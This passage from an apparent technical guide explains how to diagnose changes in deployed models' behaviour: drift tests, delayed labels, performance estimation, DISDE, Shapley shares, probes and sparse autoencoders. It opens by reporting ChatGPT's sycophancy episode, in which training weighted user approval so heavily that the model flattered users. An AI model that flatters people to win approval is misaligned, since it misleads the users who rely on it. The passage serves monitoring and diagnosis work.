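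OpenAI knew much less about which change was responsible. It first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, its "early assessment" was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may all have contributed when combined. It believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Willison (2025) had suspected ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

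In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's teams had found "the culprit": training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This is plausible, since users tend to rate flattery highly. But neither OpenAI's account nor theirs describes retraining the update without the thumbs-up signal, and then without each of the other changes in turn, which would settle the question. Adding the changes to the old version one at a time would not be enough if they caused harm only in combination. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside to verify them.

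### A test made only of primes

A fixed set of test questions doesn't depend on what users like, but its composition can mislead. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on 500 questions that used only prime numbers. They reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

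To support their criticism in AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the same four versions on 500 composite numbers. Each number was a product of two primes, with no factor below 30, so that the models couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. They found that GPT-3.5 had also been guessing, but its guesses had shifted the other way, from "composite" to "prime".

A little algebra shows what each kind of test can detect. Let π be the share of primes in the test, a the share of primes that a model calls prime, and b the share of composites that it calls composite. Then

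accuracy = πa + (1 − π)b.

The 2023 test used only primes (π = 1), so accuracy was simply a, the share of primes the model labelled correctly. A model that says "prime" at a fixed rate, whatever the number, has b = 1 − a, where b is its accuracy on composites. It therefore scores 50% on a balanced test (π = 0.5) whatever that rate is. The balanced test avoids the false alarm about ability, but it also misses the flip in the model's default answer. Charting a and b separately would let an operator detect changes in both ability and the default answer.

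Chen and colleagues offered a possible explanation. They had asked the models to think step by step, and the June version of GPT-4 had stopped doing so, with its average reply shrinking from 821.2 characters to 3.8. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change but found that even the models that wrote out steps only listed the possible divisors without trying them, so the missing steps probably made little difference to ability. They guessed that fine-tuning had exposed some versions to more questions about primes and others to more about composites, but nobody outside OpenAI could check this.

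The same study found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered had fallen from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. A revised version of the study that August removed the marks and found that GPT-4's score had risen from about 50% in March to 70% in June. The first result is useful to a company whose software feeds the output straight into another program, and the second to somebody who wants to know whether the model writes better code.

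### Outcomes that arrive late

An accuracy chart for a model that predicts events needs labels, the true outcomes to compare with the predictions, and these often arrive late. Leest and colleagues point out that a bank may learn of a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and of a default only months after granting the loan. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* mentions models that predict whether a patient will die within six months. If such a model breaks on 1 January, the first complete labels for the affected predictions arrive in July, and by then the hospital may have changed several other things.

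Labels that arrive early are a biased sample. A death is known within days, but a patient counts as a survivor only after six months, so every known outcome among last month's patients is a death. Leest and colleagues similarly left the most recent loans out of one test because their data included those loans only if they had ended early. While they wait for labels, operators often chart changes in the input data, although these changes correlate only weakly with actual losses of performance.

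### Outcomes that the predictions changed

A prediction can also alter the outcome used to test it. Suppose a hospital model monitors 1,000 patients and raises an alert for 100, of whom 60 would deteriorate without treatment. Another 40 patients will deteriorate but receive no alert. The model's precision, the share of alerts that are right, is 60%. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients that it flags, is also 60%.

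Now doctors treat everyone with an alert and save half of the 60 who would otherwise deteriorate. The records show 30 deteriorations among the 100 alerts, so precision appears to be 30% and sensitivity 30 out of 70, or 43%. The model hasn't changed. Its performance appears to decline because its alerts helped doctors prevent deteriorations. If the doctors later tire of the alerts and ignore them, more patients will deteriorate and the dashboard will show precision rising back to 60%.

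Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used a published hospital model to simulate how acting on a model's predictions changes its measured accuracy. They kept the model unchanged and edited the patient records as if doctors had treated more of the patients it flagged and some of those treatments had worked. Two standard measures of accuracy fell substantially as treatment became more frequent and more effective. In further simulations, when the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the observed precision by about 65%. Change-point alarms don't solve the problem. The preprint cites earlier simulations in which a CUSUM alarm became less effective as clinicians trusted the model more.

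Ansari and colleagues propose a correction, which for precision is

true precision = observed precision − CE / P(A),

where P(A) is the share of patients who get an alert and CE is the effect of having the model on the share of all patients who deteriorate. In the example P(A) is 10% and CE is −3 points, because the alerts prevent 30 deteriorations among 1,000 patients. This gives 0.30 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.60, the correct figure.

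The correction worked well in the simulations, which assume that the model affects patients only through its alerts. In a real hospital, CE is hard to estimate because doing so requires knowing how well the treatment works and assuming that no unrecorded factor influences both who gets treated and who deteriorates. The hospital can't test that assumption with its monitoring records. It could avoid the assumption by withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients and measuring the model's accuracy on them, but this may put those patients at risk once doctors rely on the alerts.

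## What shifts in the input data can explain

The outcomes a model predicts may take months to arrive, but its inputs are available at once. Many operators therefore compare recent inputs with those from an earlier period in which the model worked well. Feature drift is a change in P(X), the frequency of different inputs X. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each outcome Y given the input X. A lender has feature drift if it starts to receive more applications from students, and concept drift if students with a given income and credit history begin to default more often.

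A network computes its outputs from its inputs, so concept drift can make the outputs wrong more often but cannot change them. If a chatbot with the same weights and software refuses more requests than last month, the cause may be feature drift but can't be concept drift alone.

### Tests for drift

Operators detect feature drift with two-sample tests, which measure how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single numerical input. It compares the share of each sample at or below each value v, and the test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. If both samples have n observations and come from the same distribution, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time. That threshold is 0.061 for a thousand observations and 0.0019 for a million, so a service with heavy traffic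 can get alarms when the shares differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes this as a general-purpose test and recommends the Anderson–Darling test for shifts in rare events. Both tests assume independent observations. Logs often violate that assumption because one user sends many similar requests, which makes the evidence for a shift look stronger than it is.

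Images and text have too many dimensions for such tests to work well on the raw inputs. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of compressing the inputs first. Across the shifts it covered, two-sample tests on the output of a pre-trained classifier were best at detecting them. Operators have to use the same classifier in both periods, or the test may detect a change in the classifier. They can test for concept drift in a similar way by comparing the model's errors in the two periods, but they need to know the outcomes to do so.

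A drift alarm detects a shift in the input data but does not show whether the shift did any harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines shifts in the data given to TabPFN, a neural network for tables, and counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than about 4.8 percentage points, the margin it allows for chance with 1,280 samples. On Adult Income, a census dataset, the inputs shifted substantially and accuracy rose. According to the literature that *Severe but Harmless* (2026) reviews, the size of a shift does not consistently track the loss of performance, though one comparison across time-series datasets found a correlation above 0.60. That correlation might not hold from week to week within one deployment. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes testing for harm directly, with an alarm that goes off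 only when the average loss so far exceeds its normal level by more than a chosen tolerance. This reduces needless alerts, but engineers still have to find out what caused the loss to increase.

Input data often shifts because of a fault in the company's own data processing. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banks, online shops and other firms. Corrupted, stale or missing data were the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven groups. One team had discovered only after a few months that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data. The participants were volunteers recalling memorable incidents, so we can't use the result to estimate how often broken software causes drift alarms, but it gives good reason to suspect a broken pipeline whenever the inputs shift.

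### One record with several causes

The source of a shift matters. In the music service's cancellation model, Leest and colleagues' main example, recorded activity can fall because subscribers listen less or because the table join that matches them to their listening events fails and leaves zeros.

In an invented example, a service has 1,000 subscribers, of whom 800 are active and 200 are inactive. Among the active subscribers 10% cancel, and among the inactive ones 60% do. The model predicts that every subscriber recorded as inactive will cancel. It is right about the 720 active subscribers who stay and the 120 inactive ones who leave, so its accuracy is 84%. Some months later, 600 subscribers are recorded as inactive. This increase has at least three possible explanations.

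| What happened | Really inactive | Joins that failed | Recorded as inactive | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 200 | none | 200 | 84% | 0.60 |
| Subscribers listen less | 600 | none | 600 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Joins fail at random | 200 | half | 600 | 52% | 0.40 |
| Both | 400 | a third | 600 | 62% | 0.58 |

The F1 score is a common measure of how well a model predicts rare events. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the cancellations the model predicted, FP its false alarms and FN the cancellations it missed. When subscribers really listen less, accuracy falls but F1 rises, because the model now predicts 360 of the 400 cancellations, compared with 120 of 200 before.

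The last three rows have the same recorded inputs, so every drift test gives the same result for all three. The predictions are the same too. If the model were a neural network, its activations would also be the same, because it computes them from the recorded inputs.

### Estimating performance without outcomes

Operators who don't want to wait for outcomes can estimate current performance from the earlier period, for which they have them. Importance weighting gives each earlier record a weight

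w(x) = P_now(x) / P_earlier(x),

so that inputs that have become more common count for more. In the example, an active subscriber gets a weight of 400/800 = 0.5 and an inactive one 600/200 = 3. The 720 correct predictions for active subscribers now count as 360, and the 120 for inactive ones also count as 360. The estimate is 720 out of 1,000, or 72%. With many inputs, engineers usually train a second classifier to tell current records from earlier ones and compute the weights from its probabilities.

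This estimate is correct if subscribers really listen less, but 20 points too high if the joins failed. Importance weighting assumes that P(Y | X) has stayed the same for the recorded inputs, and the join failure changes it. The 600 subscribers recorded as inactive now include 400 who are still active, so only 27% of the 600 cancel instead of 60%. This change looks like concept drift, although nobody's listening or loyalty has changed. The method also needs every kind of current input to have occurred in the earlier period, because it can only reweight examples from that period.

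Optimal transport starts from the opposite assumption. It pairs current records with earlier ones so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, and then gives each current record its partner's known outcome. Formally, it chooses the pairing π that minimises

Σ c(x, x′) π(x, x′),

where x is an earlier record, x′ a current one, π(x, x′) the share of the data that this pair accounts for, and c the cost of pairing them, often the squared distance. In the example, 400 active records pair with active ones and 200 inactive records with inactive ones. The other 400 current records say "inactive" but have to pair with subscribers who used to be active, of whom only 10% cancelled. The model therefore appears to be right about 360 + 120 + 40 = 520 subscribers, or 52%. That is correct for the join failure and 20 points too low if people really listen less.

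Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, developed this use of optimal transport for shifts that preserve the outcome, such as dirt on a camera lens, which changes a photograph but not the object in it. They prove that if the outcome probabilities of partners differ by at most ε, the estimated loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within 2ε of the true loss. When they simulated camera faults on images, the outcomes carried over correctly in more than 85% of cases. But if 400 subscribers have lost interest in the service, and their true chance of cancelling is 60% while their partners' was 10%, then ε is 0.5 and the guarantee allows an error of up to 1, the full range of the scale. Decker and colleagues also cite proofs that nobody can reliably estimate performance without outcomes if the shift could be of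 any kind, so every such method has to assume something about the source of the shift.

Leest and colleagues tried both methods on public data from a music service. They simulated a change in user behaviour by drawing less active users more often, and a join failure by setting the activity columns to zero in a random half of the records. The table gives the average distance between estimated and actual F1 over 30 random draws.

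| Simulated change | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users are less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failure | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes occurred together, each method did worse than assuming that F1 had stayed the same. That assumption probably did well by luck. In the invented example, lower activity raises F1 and failed joins lower it, so when both occur F1 falls only from 0.60 to 0.58, while importance weighting estimates 0.72 and optimal transport 0.40. The same cancellation would explain why, in the experiment, assuming no change gave a smaller error with both changes than with either one alone.

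The classifier in this test, LightGBM, combines many decision trees. A neural network would have produced different errors, but the ambiguity would have been the same because it arises before the data reach any model. The larger experiments in the same work include small neural networks.

The records left by real causes usually differ more than those in the invented example. A failed join writes zeros into a whole group of columns overnight, whereas people who lose interest often listen a little less each week. If the failures are random, columns from other tables, such as the payment method, should not change. Practitioners use clues like these. One team in the focus groups of Leest and colleagues acts on a shift only when several signals, such as missing values and predictions, change together. In one incident, every customer segment changed at once, which pointed to an internal fault,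 and the cause turned out to be an outage in an upstream system.

### What the pipeline has to record

Leest and colleagues propose recording what the pipeline did rather than guessing the source of a shift. For each prediction, the software should log whether the join succeeded, whether a value was missing before the software filled it in, how old the data snapshot was, how far processing lagged behind incoming events, and which version of the code computed the inputs. It should also keep the raw data used to compute each input, so that engineers can check whether the same data still give the same result.

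The engineers can then reproduce each change on the earlier records, whose outcomes they know. In the last row of the invented example, the log shows that a third of the joins failed. Among subscribers whose joins succeeded, 60% are active, down from 80%. So the engineers weight the 800 active subscribers by 0.75 and the 200 inactive ones by 2, and write zeros for a random third of the records. They then run the model and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. This gives 62%, the correct figure. But if joins fail mainly for new accounts, the subscribers whose joins succeeded no longer represent all subscribers, and the 60% may be wrong.

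The engineers can also repeat the test with one fault repaired. The difference,

gain = V(current users, pipeline with this fault repaired) − V(current users, current pipeline),

where V is performance, estimates what the repair is worth. In a simulated twelve-week run of the churn model, Leest and colleagues injected five faults. In week 6 many joins to the user-profile table failed, but repairing them would have gained little, and a changed payment mapping did the most harm. In week 9 the most valuable repair was to correct the units of money, yet a test on the old mix of users rated it as slightly harmful. In week 12, replacing an outdated activity snapshot with a fresh one would have lowered F1. An engineer who started with the largest alarm would have made some poor choices.

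In most of the experiments, which used fifteen datasets and six kinds of fault, reproducing both the user change and the fault gave the best estimates, though the errors were still substantial. For missing values in the churn data, the average error in F1 was 0.07, compared with 0.11 for assuming no change, 0.10 for importance weighting and 0.16 for optimal transport. The researchers injected the faults themselves and, in the main tests, assumed that the engineers had already identified them. In the twelve-week run, the method missed a sharp drop in week 8 that was unrelated to the injected faults. The share of subscribers who cancelled nearly doubled that week, and the cause remains unknown. If the cause lay with the subscribers, no log of the pipeline would have recorded it.

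*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing a causal diagram of the pipeline and of the outside world that supplies its data, then tracing a shift upstream through both. If user activity has changed and neither a logged fault nor a known outside event accounts for it, the procedure returns "Cannot Determine", because an unrecorded fault and an unrecorded change in users both remain possible.

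### Dividing a drop by type of shift

Once outcomes are available for both periods, analysts can divide a loss of performance among the shifts that accompanied it. DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition, is a method for this from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Let P be the earlier distribution and Q the current one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss on input x under each. One can compare R_P and R_Q only on inputs that occur in both periods, so the method defines a shared distribution S that gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

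s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The first term is large if familiar but difficult inputs have become more common. The second measures how the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, on inputs common to both periods. The third is large if the model does badly on inputs that used to be rare or absent.

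In the invented churn example, S is 64% active and 36% inactive. If subscribers really listen less, the error rate rises by 12 points, which DISDE divides into 4.8, 0 and 7.2. If the joins fail, it rises by 32 points, which DISDE divides into 4.8, 12 and 15.2. The middle term distinguishes these two causes, which no test on the inputs alone could do. But it does not identify the failed join as the cause, because the records, including outcomes, would look the same if 600 subscribers had become inactive and inactive subscribers had become more loyal. Cai and colleagues suggest responding to a large middle term by collecting new data or adding inputs to the model, which would waste money if the service only needed to repair a join.

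In one test of DISDE, a model that predicted whether people had jobs was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. DISDE attributed much of the loss to a change in the relationship between the model's inputs and employment. The researchers had deliberately withheld information about people's education, and when they added it, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. An analyst who didn't know this information had been withheld would have had to guess that it was missing.

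More recent methods locate the change more precisely. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, search for a small set of inputs whose relation to the outcome has changed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether performance fell sharply for any sizeable subgroup, and then which inputs explain the drop. *ShapShift* (2026) attributes changes in a model's predictions to changes within subgroups. In the churn example, methods like these would probably point to recorded activity, which is a useful place to start, but they would not show whether the join or the subscribers had changed.

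### Shapley shares

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide a drop among any number of changed distributions. They assume that analysts know the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, that they have recorded every variable in it, and that they have labelled data from both periods. For any set C of changes, Val(C) is the difference in performance when only those changes have happened. The share of a change d out of n changes is

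share(d) = (1/n) Σ_C [Val(C ∪ {d}) − Val(C)] / (n−1 choose |C|),

where the sum runs over all sets C of the other changes. In other words, one adds the changes one at a time, notes how much performance moves when d arrives, and averages over every possible order.

The company assistant whose success rate fell from 88% to 79% has two changes, the mix of requests and the update. (Zhang and colleagues keep the model fixed, but the arithmetic is the same if the update counts as one of the changes.) The new mix alone gives 77.5%, so Val(mix) = −10.5. The update alone gives 89.2%, so Val(update) = +1.2. Together they give −9. The shares are

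mix: ½ [−10.5 + (−9 − 1.2)] = −10.35

update: ½ [1.2 + (−9 + 10.5)] = +1.35.

They add up to −9, as Shapley shares always add up to the total.

Each number inside the brackets is a causal effect of the update. Removing the update now would lower the success rate by 1.5 points, and installing it on the old traffic would have raised the rate by 1.2. No such experiment would yield 1.35. The two effects differ by 0.3 points because the changes interact, and the Shapley formula assigns half of this difference to each change. This equal split is fair, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the system.

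This matters little when only 0.3 points are at stake, but it matters much more for the two changes that raised an error rate from 2% to 30% in an earlier example. Each change gets a Shapley share of 14 points, whether either alone was enough to cause the errors or both were needed. But undoing one change achieves nothing if either was enough, and removes the whole rise if both were needed. Engineers who want to predict the effect of a repair should therefore compute its gain under current conditions, and use Shapley shares at most to decide what to examine first.

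The shares also depend on the causal graph, which the method takes as given. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Y as φX. In one scenario, X influences Y and the average of X moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In another, Y influences X and the average of Y moves in the same way. The average squared error changes by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both, but the whole change is due to X in the first scenario and to Y in the second. Analysts generally cannot learn the direction of influence from observational data alone, so they need another source for it. The shares add up to the total change even if the assumed direction is wrong, so checking the sum will not reveal the mistake.

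In one case the researchers followed up the method's estimate by retraining the model. They had trained it to predict deaths in intensive care on data from hospitals in the American Midwest and tested it on hospitals in the South, where its error was higher. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase to the patients' ages. When the researchers retrained the model with older patients added to the training data, it lost 36.6% less performance between the two regions. The figures are reasonably close, though retraining a model is a different intervention from restoring the old mix of ages. The researchers had also removed many of the older patients from the Midwestern data beforehand, so they knew the method should identify age as a factor.

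## What activation visualisations and probes can show

When logs of inputs and outcomes are consistent with several causes, engineers who have a network's weights can also examine its internal activations. A single request to a large language model produces millions of activations, so engineers rely on software that turns some of them into pictures, lists or scores.

### How the displays are made

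A heat map is a grid whose colours show how large the activations are. It might have a row for each layer (one stage of the computation) and a column for each token. An attention map is a similar grid that shows how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

To find out what a neuron or feature responds to, engineers often run a large collection of texts or images through the network and list the inputs that activate it most. Another method, feature visualisation, starts from a random image and adjusts it step by step to maximise the neuron's activation.

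A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that a given output depends on most. Many methods compute the gradient ∂y/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output y would change if pixel i became slightly brighter.

A probe is a small classifier that somebody trains to read a property from the activations. To build one that detects medical emergencies, engineers collect messages that people have labelled as emergencies or not, record the activations h for each message, and choose numbers w and b so that

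p(emergency | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the emergencies and close to 0 for the rest. The network's own weights stay as they were.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need labelled examples. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions dᵢ from a large set:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each direction is a feature, and almost all of the strengths fᵢ are zero for any given token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with one SAE with 131,000 features for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9b model. Fewer than 60 were active at a time. For each feature, another language model read 40 snippets of text that activated it and wrote a short label. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. A dashboard can then plot how often each labelled feature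 is active each day.

The labels are only approximate. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples were concise but often did not fit the weaker ones, while labels based on a wider sample were sometimes too broad to mean much. A label based on inputs can also fail to describe a feature's effect on the output. For example, one feature made the model write words associated with reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple description.

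### What the displays can support

If a probe can detect a property in messages it was not trained on, the network's activations contain information about that property. This can rule out some explanations for a change in behaviour. Suppose a medical chatbot stops telling people with urgent symptoms to seek help. If a probe of its late layers still picks out the urgent messages, the symptoms must have reached the network, so the cause is not a fault that cut them out of the prompt. A failed probe is harder to interpret. A probe trained on the earlier version of the network may fail on the changed version because the same information now lies in a different direction, so engineers should train a new probe before they conclude that the information is gone.

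Displays can also show a difference in internal activity between two periods even when the network has not changed. For example, if a feature is active on 80% of medical requests and 1% of all others, and medical requests rise from 5% to 10% of the traffic, the share of requests that activate the feature rises from about 5% to about 9%. The network still treats every request as before. The choice of text had a similar effect in the work of Paulo and colleagues. In the Gemma SAE, 15% of the features never activated on one text collection, but only 1% never activated on another that was closer to the SAE's training data. Switching from the first collection to the second would therefore have made at least 14% of the features appear to switch on.

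Comparing many features also produces more false alarms, as splitting a dashboard into many charts does. If nothing had changed between two weeks, testing 131,000 features at the 5% significance level would still flag about 6,550 of them.

Engineers can avoid the effects of changing traffic by recording activations for the same stored prompts in both periods. If the activations differ, the weights, the instructions, the input pipeline or the arithmetic must have changed. If every activation in the last layer is the same but the outputs differ, the cause must lie in a later step, such as the code that chooses tokens. Engineers can conclude this only if they compare the whole layer, because a chart showing that a few features stayed level doesn't show whether the others changed.

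Displays are probably most useful for suggesting what to test. The fine-tuned medical model that Ciaperoni and colleagues studied differed from the original mainly in its last three layers, so engineers could start there. A list of features can also draw attention to a possibility that nobody had considered, even if most of the list turns out to be irrelevant.

### Encoded information and used information

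A network can contain information that it does not use. Imagine a very small network that scores how urgently staff should answer a message. Its last step is

y = 2·h2 + 0·h1,

where h1 and h2 are activations. An urgent message usually sets h1 to 3 and h2 to 1, and any other message usually sets both to 0. Before deployment 10% of the messages are urgent, and afterwards 40% are. The table gives the averages when the two activations always move together.

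| | Before | After | After, with h1 reset to 0 | After, with h2 reset to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average h1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Average h2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average y | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

A display that ranks activations by how much they rose would put h1 first. A probe that classifies a message as urgent when h1 is above 1.5 would be right every time, and h1 would correlate perfectly with the score. Yet resetting h1 leaves y unchanged, because the network encodes urgency in both activations but uses only h2 to compute y.

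More records of the same kind would not reveal how y depends on h1 and h2. As long as h1 is always three times h2, any formula y = a·h1 + b·h2 with 3a + b = 2 fits the data exactly. For example, a = 2/3 and b = 0 gives a formula in which y depends only on h1.

If the two activations sometimes differ, the records can be enough to show which one affects the score. For example, one message in a thousand might be a joke about an emergency, which sets h1 to 3 but leaves h2 at 0. The score for these messages is 0, so an engineer who finds them in the log can see that h1 does not affect it. She could also tell this from the zero in the formula. Neither method works as well in a large network, where an unusual message changes thousands of activations and each of them affects the output through many later layers.

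Finding that the network uses h2 does not fully explain the rise in y either, because h2 itself rose when more people sent urgent messages. The network scored each message exactly as before. The display can also fail to show a change in the network. If an update replaced the 2 in the formula with a 4, the scores would double while h1 and h2 stayed level.

### Displays of randomised networks

A convincing visualisation can have little to do with what a network has learned. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe a 2018 test in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers. Many saliency methods produced almost the same maps after the change. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in a picture without using the network. People tend to find outlines meaningful,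 so such a map looks like a sensible explanation of why a network recognised a cat.

Feature visualisation can misrepresent what a neuron responds to. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example in which a neuron responds to images of random static. An algorithm that searches for the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this criticism to probes, SAEs and some causal methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

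Researchers gave BERT, a well-known language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Many of the directions they tested in its activations correlated with how positive the sentences were, at the 5% significance level. They say a standard correction for multiple tests would remove these results.

The correction doesn't address the second result, that a probe could also distinguish positive from negative sentences with some success. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which ones go with "wonderful" and which with "awful". The information comes from the text, and random layers do not destroy all of it.

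The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised networks. One first chooses a score T, such as the probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network (T_obs) and for each of B randomised ones (T_null). The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T_null ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1).

If 4 out of 100 randomised networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the trained network as one more draw, so p can never be zero. Twenty randomised networks are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained one, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

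The researchers applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised networks each. Probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but none did significantly better than probes of the randomised networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes of the middle layers passed the test.

The third kind of probe used a small language model, Pythia-160m, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and the final trained layers clearly passed the test.

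A probe that passes the test does better than it would have without the network's training, but this does not show that the network uses the information. For example, if training had produced h1 in the small network above, a probe of h1 could pass easily. Failing the test does not show that the information is absent or unused, either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that the layers of BERT that failed still contain information about parts of speech, much of which is already in the tokens. A network might well use information that it did not have to work out for itself.

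To explain a behaviour change, the earlier version of the network is a more useful comparison than random weights, because a probe could pass the test against random weights on both the earlier and the changed version. The test's formula does not require the alternative networks to be random, and the paper suggests partly trained versions as one option.

### Readable patterns in latent reasoning models

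Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in words. A latent reasoning model instead feeds its last-layer activations back in as its next input several times before it answers. Researchers call these activations latent thoughts. Nobody can read them directly, so it is very tempting to decode them and treat the result as the model's reasoning.

Coconut and CODI are two well-known ways to train such models. Earlier researchers had reported that when a Coconut model had to find a route through a network of linked facts, its thoughts seemed to hold several routes at once and then settle on the right one, as in a breadth-first search. They had also reported that a CODI model's thoughts on school arithmetic often decoded to the correct intermediate results, as if the model were using a scratchpad.

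Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether these patterns depend on latent reasoning. They trained both kinds of model, starting from the small language model GPT-2, along with several controls. One control, pause-as-thought, went through the same training stages as Coconut but used learned filler tokens in place of thoughts, so it never fed anything back. It still showed the same search pattern as Coconut. On arithmetic, its filler positions decoded to correct intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did. Another control kept Coconut's feedback but mixed up some of the training stages, and its search pattern was reversed. Attention maps were no better as evidence, because even plain GPT-2, with no latent training, attended substantially to the thought positions when the researchers inserted them.

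The researchers then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy again.

| Model | Routes | Routes, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut's search pattern appears on the route task, where removing the thoughts lowers its score by 0.2 points. Coconut therefore doesn't need the pattern, whatever it represents, to get those answers right. On arithmetic, the thoughts matter a lot, but their readability is a poor guide to how much. Removing them lowered Pause-as-thought's score by 5 points and CODI's by 16, although Pause-as-thought had more readable positions.

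Repeating the experiment with a version of Llama 3.2 that has about a billion weights produced the opposite mismatch. CODI's thoughts no longer showed the regular scratchpad pattern, but removing them still lowered its arithmetic accuracy from 44.6% to 23.5%. A monitor that checked for the pattern would have missed the model's reliance on its thoughts.

The thoughts may still influence the route task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example of how such an influence can be missed. Two activations A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and either is enough to make the output 1. Switching A off changes nothing because B still produces the same output, which is called overdetermination. But setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which no setting of h1 could do in the urgency network. Showing that an activation is unused therefore requires trying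 more than one value.

Aswal and colleagues similarly amplified the parts of each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive. On the route task, strong amplification changed the answers of Coconut and pause-as-thought significantly more often than amplifying random directions did. The thoughts could therefore affect the answers, even though the models did not need them. Very strong amplification can push activations outside a model's normal range, so this is weaker evidence about ordinary use. The models were also small, with only six latent steps, and the researchers trained a separate one for each task.

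### When correlations predict behaviour

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) defend the use of correlations inside a network, which have so far looked like a weak substitute for experiments. They argue that these correlations can predict how a model will treat new inputs, even when they do not reveal its mechanism.

They trained 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to classify strings of parentheses. The models could learn either of two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule adds that the closing ones may never outnumber the opening ones at any point along the way, or

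o(j) ≥ c(j) for every position j,

where o(j) and c(j) count the two kinds up to that position. The string)( passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule. The training data contained no strings of this sort, so both rules gave perfect scores, and ordinary tests could not show which one a model had learned.

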